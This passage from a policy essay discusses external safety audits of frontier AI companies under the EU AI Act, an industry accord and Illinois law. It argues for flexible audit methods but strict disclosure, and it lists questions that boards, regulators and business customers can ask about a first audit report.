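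The EU code is stronger than the accord because the AI Act backs it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the company's safety report and any available reports from outside evaluators. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies under the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. But a company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

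### How a federal law could replace the Illinois audits

Illinois will let a company follow a federal law instead of the state's law if the federal one requires incident reports and audits that are at least roughly as strict. But Congress could override state AI laws without requiring any audits, and Illinois would then lose its audits.

### Whether it makes sense to start loosely

The best argument for loose rules is that there are currently too few qualified auditors to do the work strict rules would require. Audit methods are also changing quickly, so a detailed test written into law in 2026 might be useless by the time a court enforced it.

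Experience so far gives this argument some support. METR went from reviewing an Anthropic pilot report in 2025 to working in the company's offices in 2026, though no law required either. SB 53 takes a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and uses what they disclose to inform later policy. It also concludes that California needs a stronger system for outside assessment. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

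Temporary rules tend to stay, which is the case against starting with loose ones. Gujarat adopted random assignment but still hadn't introduced back-checks years later. Companies that pass an easy audit in 2027 will have a reason to oppose a harder one in 2028, and their auditors may too, if they lack the skills it requires. Meanwhile, customers will write "must have an external safety audit" into contracts without specifying what kind.

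A weak audit may also give people confidence that it hasn't earned. Suppose half of all companies have adequate safeguards:

| | Adequate companies that pass | Inadequate companies that pass | Chance that a company which passed is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | | | 50% |
| Weak audit | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Strict audit | 90% | 20% | 82% |

A clean report from the weak audit should hardly change anyone's opinion of a company. If customers trust it as much as a clean report from the strict audit, they will trust many companies they shouldn't. They would have been better off with no audit, because they would have kept their original doubts.

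Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board, and nobody has to publish anything, so six companies could make the same mistake in 2027 and again in 2028. Auditors would learn much more from the early audits if they could read each other's results.

It therefore seems right to be flexible about methods and coverage, and strict about things that don't depend on better science or more auditors. If a shortage of auditors means that an audit covers two subjects instead of five, the company can still disclose which two, what it paid, and when the report is due. Solving the shortage may not require a private market. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with roughly five leading AI companies, a government could perhaps assess them faster and more independently itself.

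### What to ask about a first audit report in 2027

The first reports under these American rules will probably come from the accord, a year or more before any from Illinois. Recipients should ask what result would have led the auditor to write an unfavourable report, because the audit tested very little if neither the auditor nor the company can name such a result.

Board members can see the full report and question the auditor, so they should meet the auditor without executives in the room and ask:

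- What did you request and not get, and what would you have examined with another month?
- Did you help to write any of the standards or controls that you then checked?
- Which findings did management dispute, and how did the wording change between the first draft and the final version?
- Which problems would you want fixed before the next release? The board should then name a person and a date for each one, and decide whether the release will wait.

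A regulator can compare companies, which no single board can do:

- Which important risks did none of the six audits cover?
- Would this company have passed under another signatory's standards?
- Did the company weaken its framework or its standards shortly before the audit began?
- Does the report already contain what Illinois will require in 2028, such as the lead auditor's signature, the names of the team and their conflicts of interest? A company that leaves these out should explain why, since including them costs almost nothing.
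- Will the company let a government specialist read the unredacted report?

A business customer has less power but can refuse to buy, or can ask for better terms:

- Does the audit cover the model we will use, with the tools and data we plan to connect to it? An audit of a chatbot is weak evidence about an agent that can send emails and make payments.
- Can we read the auditor's report as well as the company's summary?
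- Will the company tell us within days if a finding lapses or the auditor withdraws it, and can we then end the contract without a penalty?
- Which of our own checks were we planning to drop because of this audit? The customer should keep any check on a risk that the auditor didn't examine.
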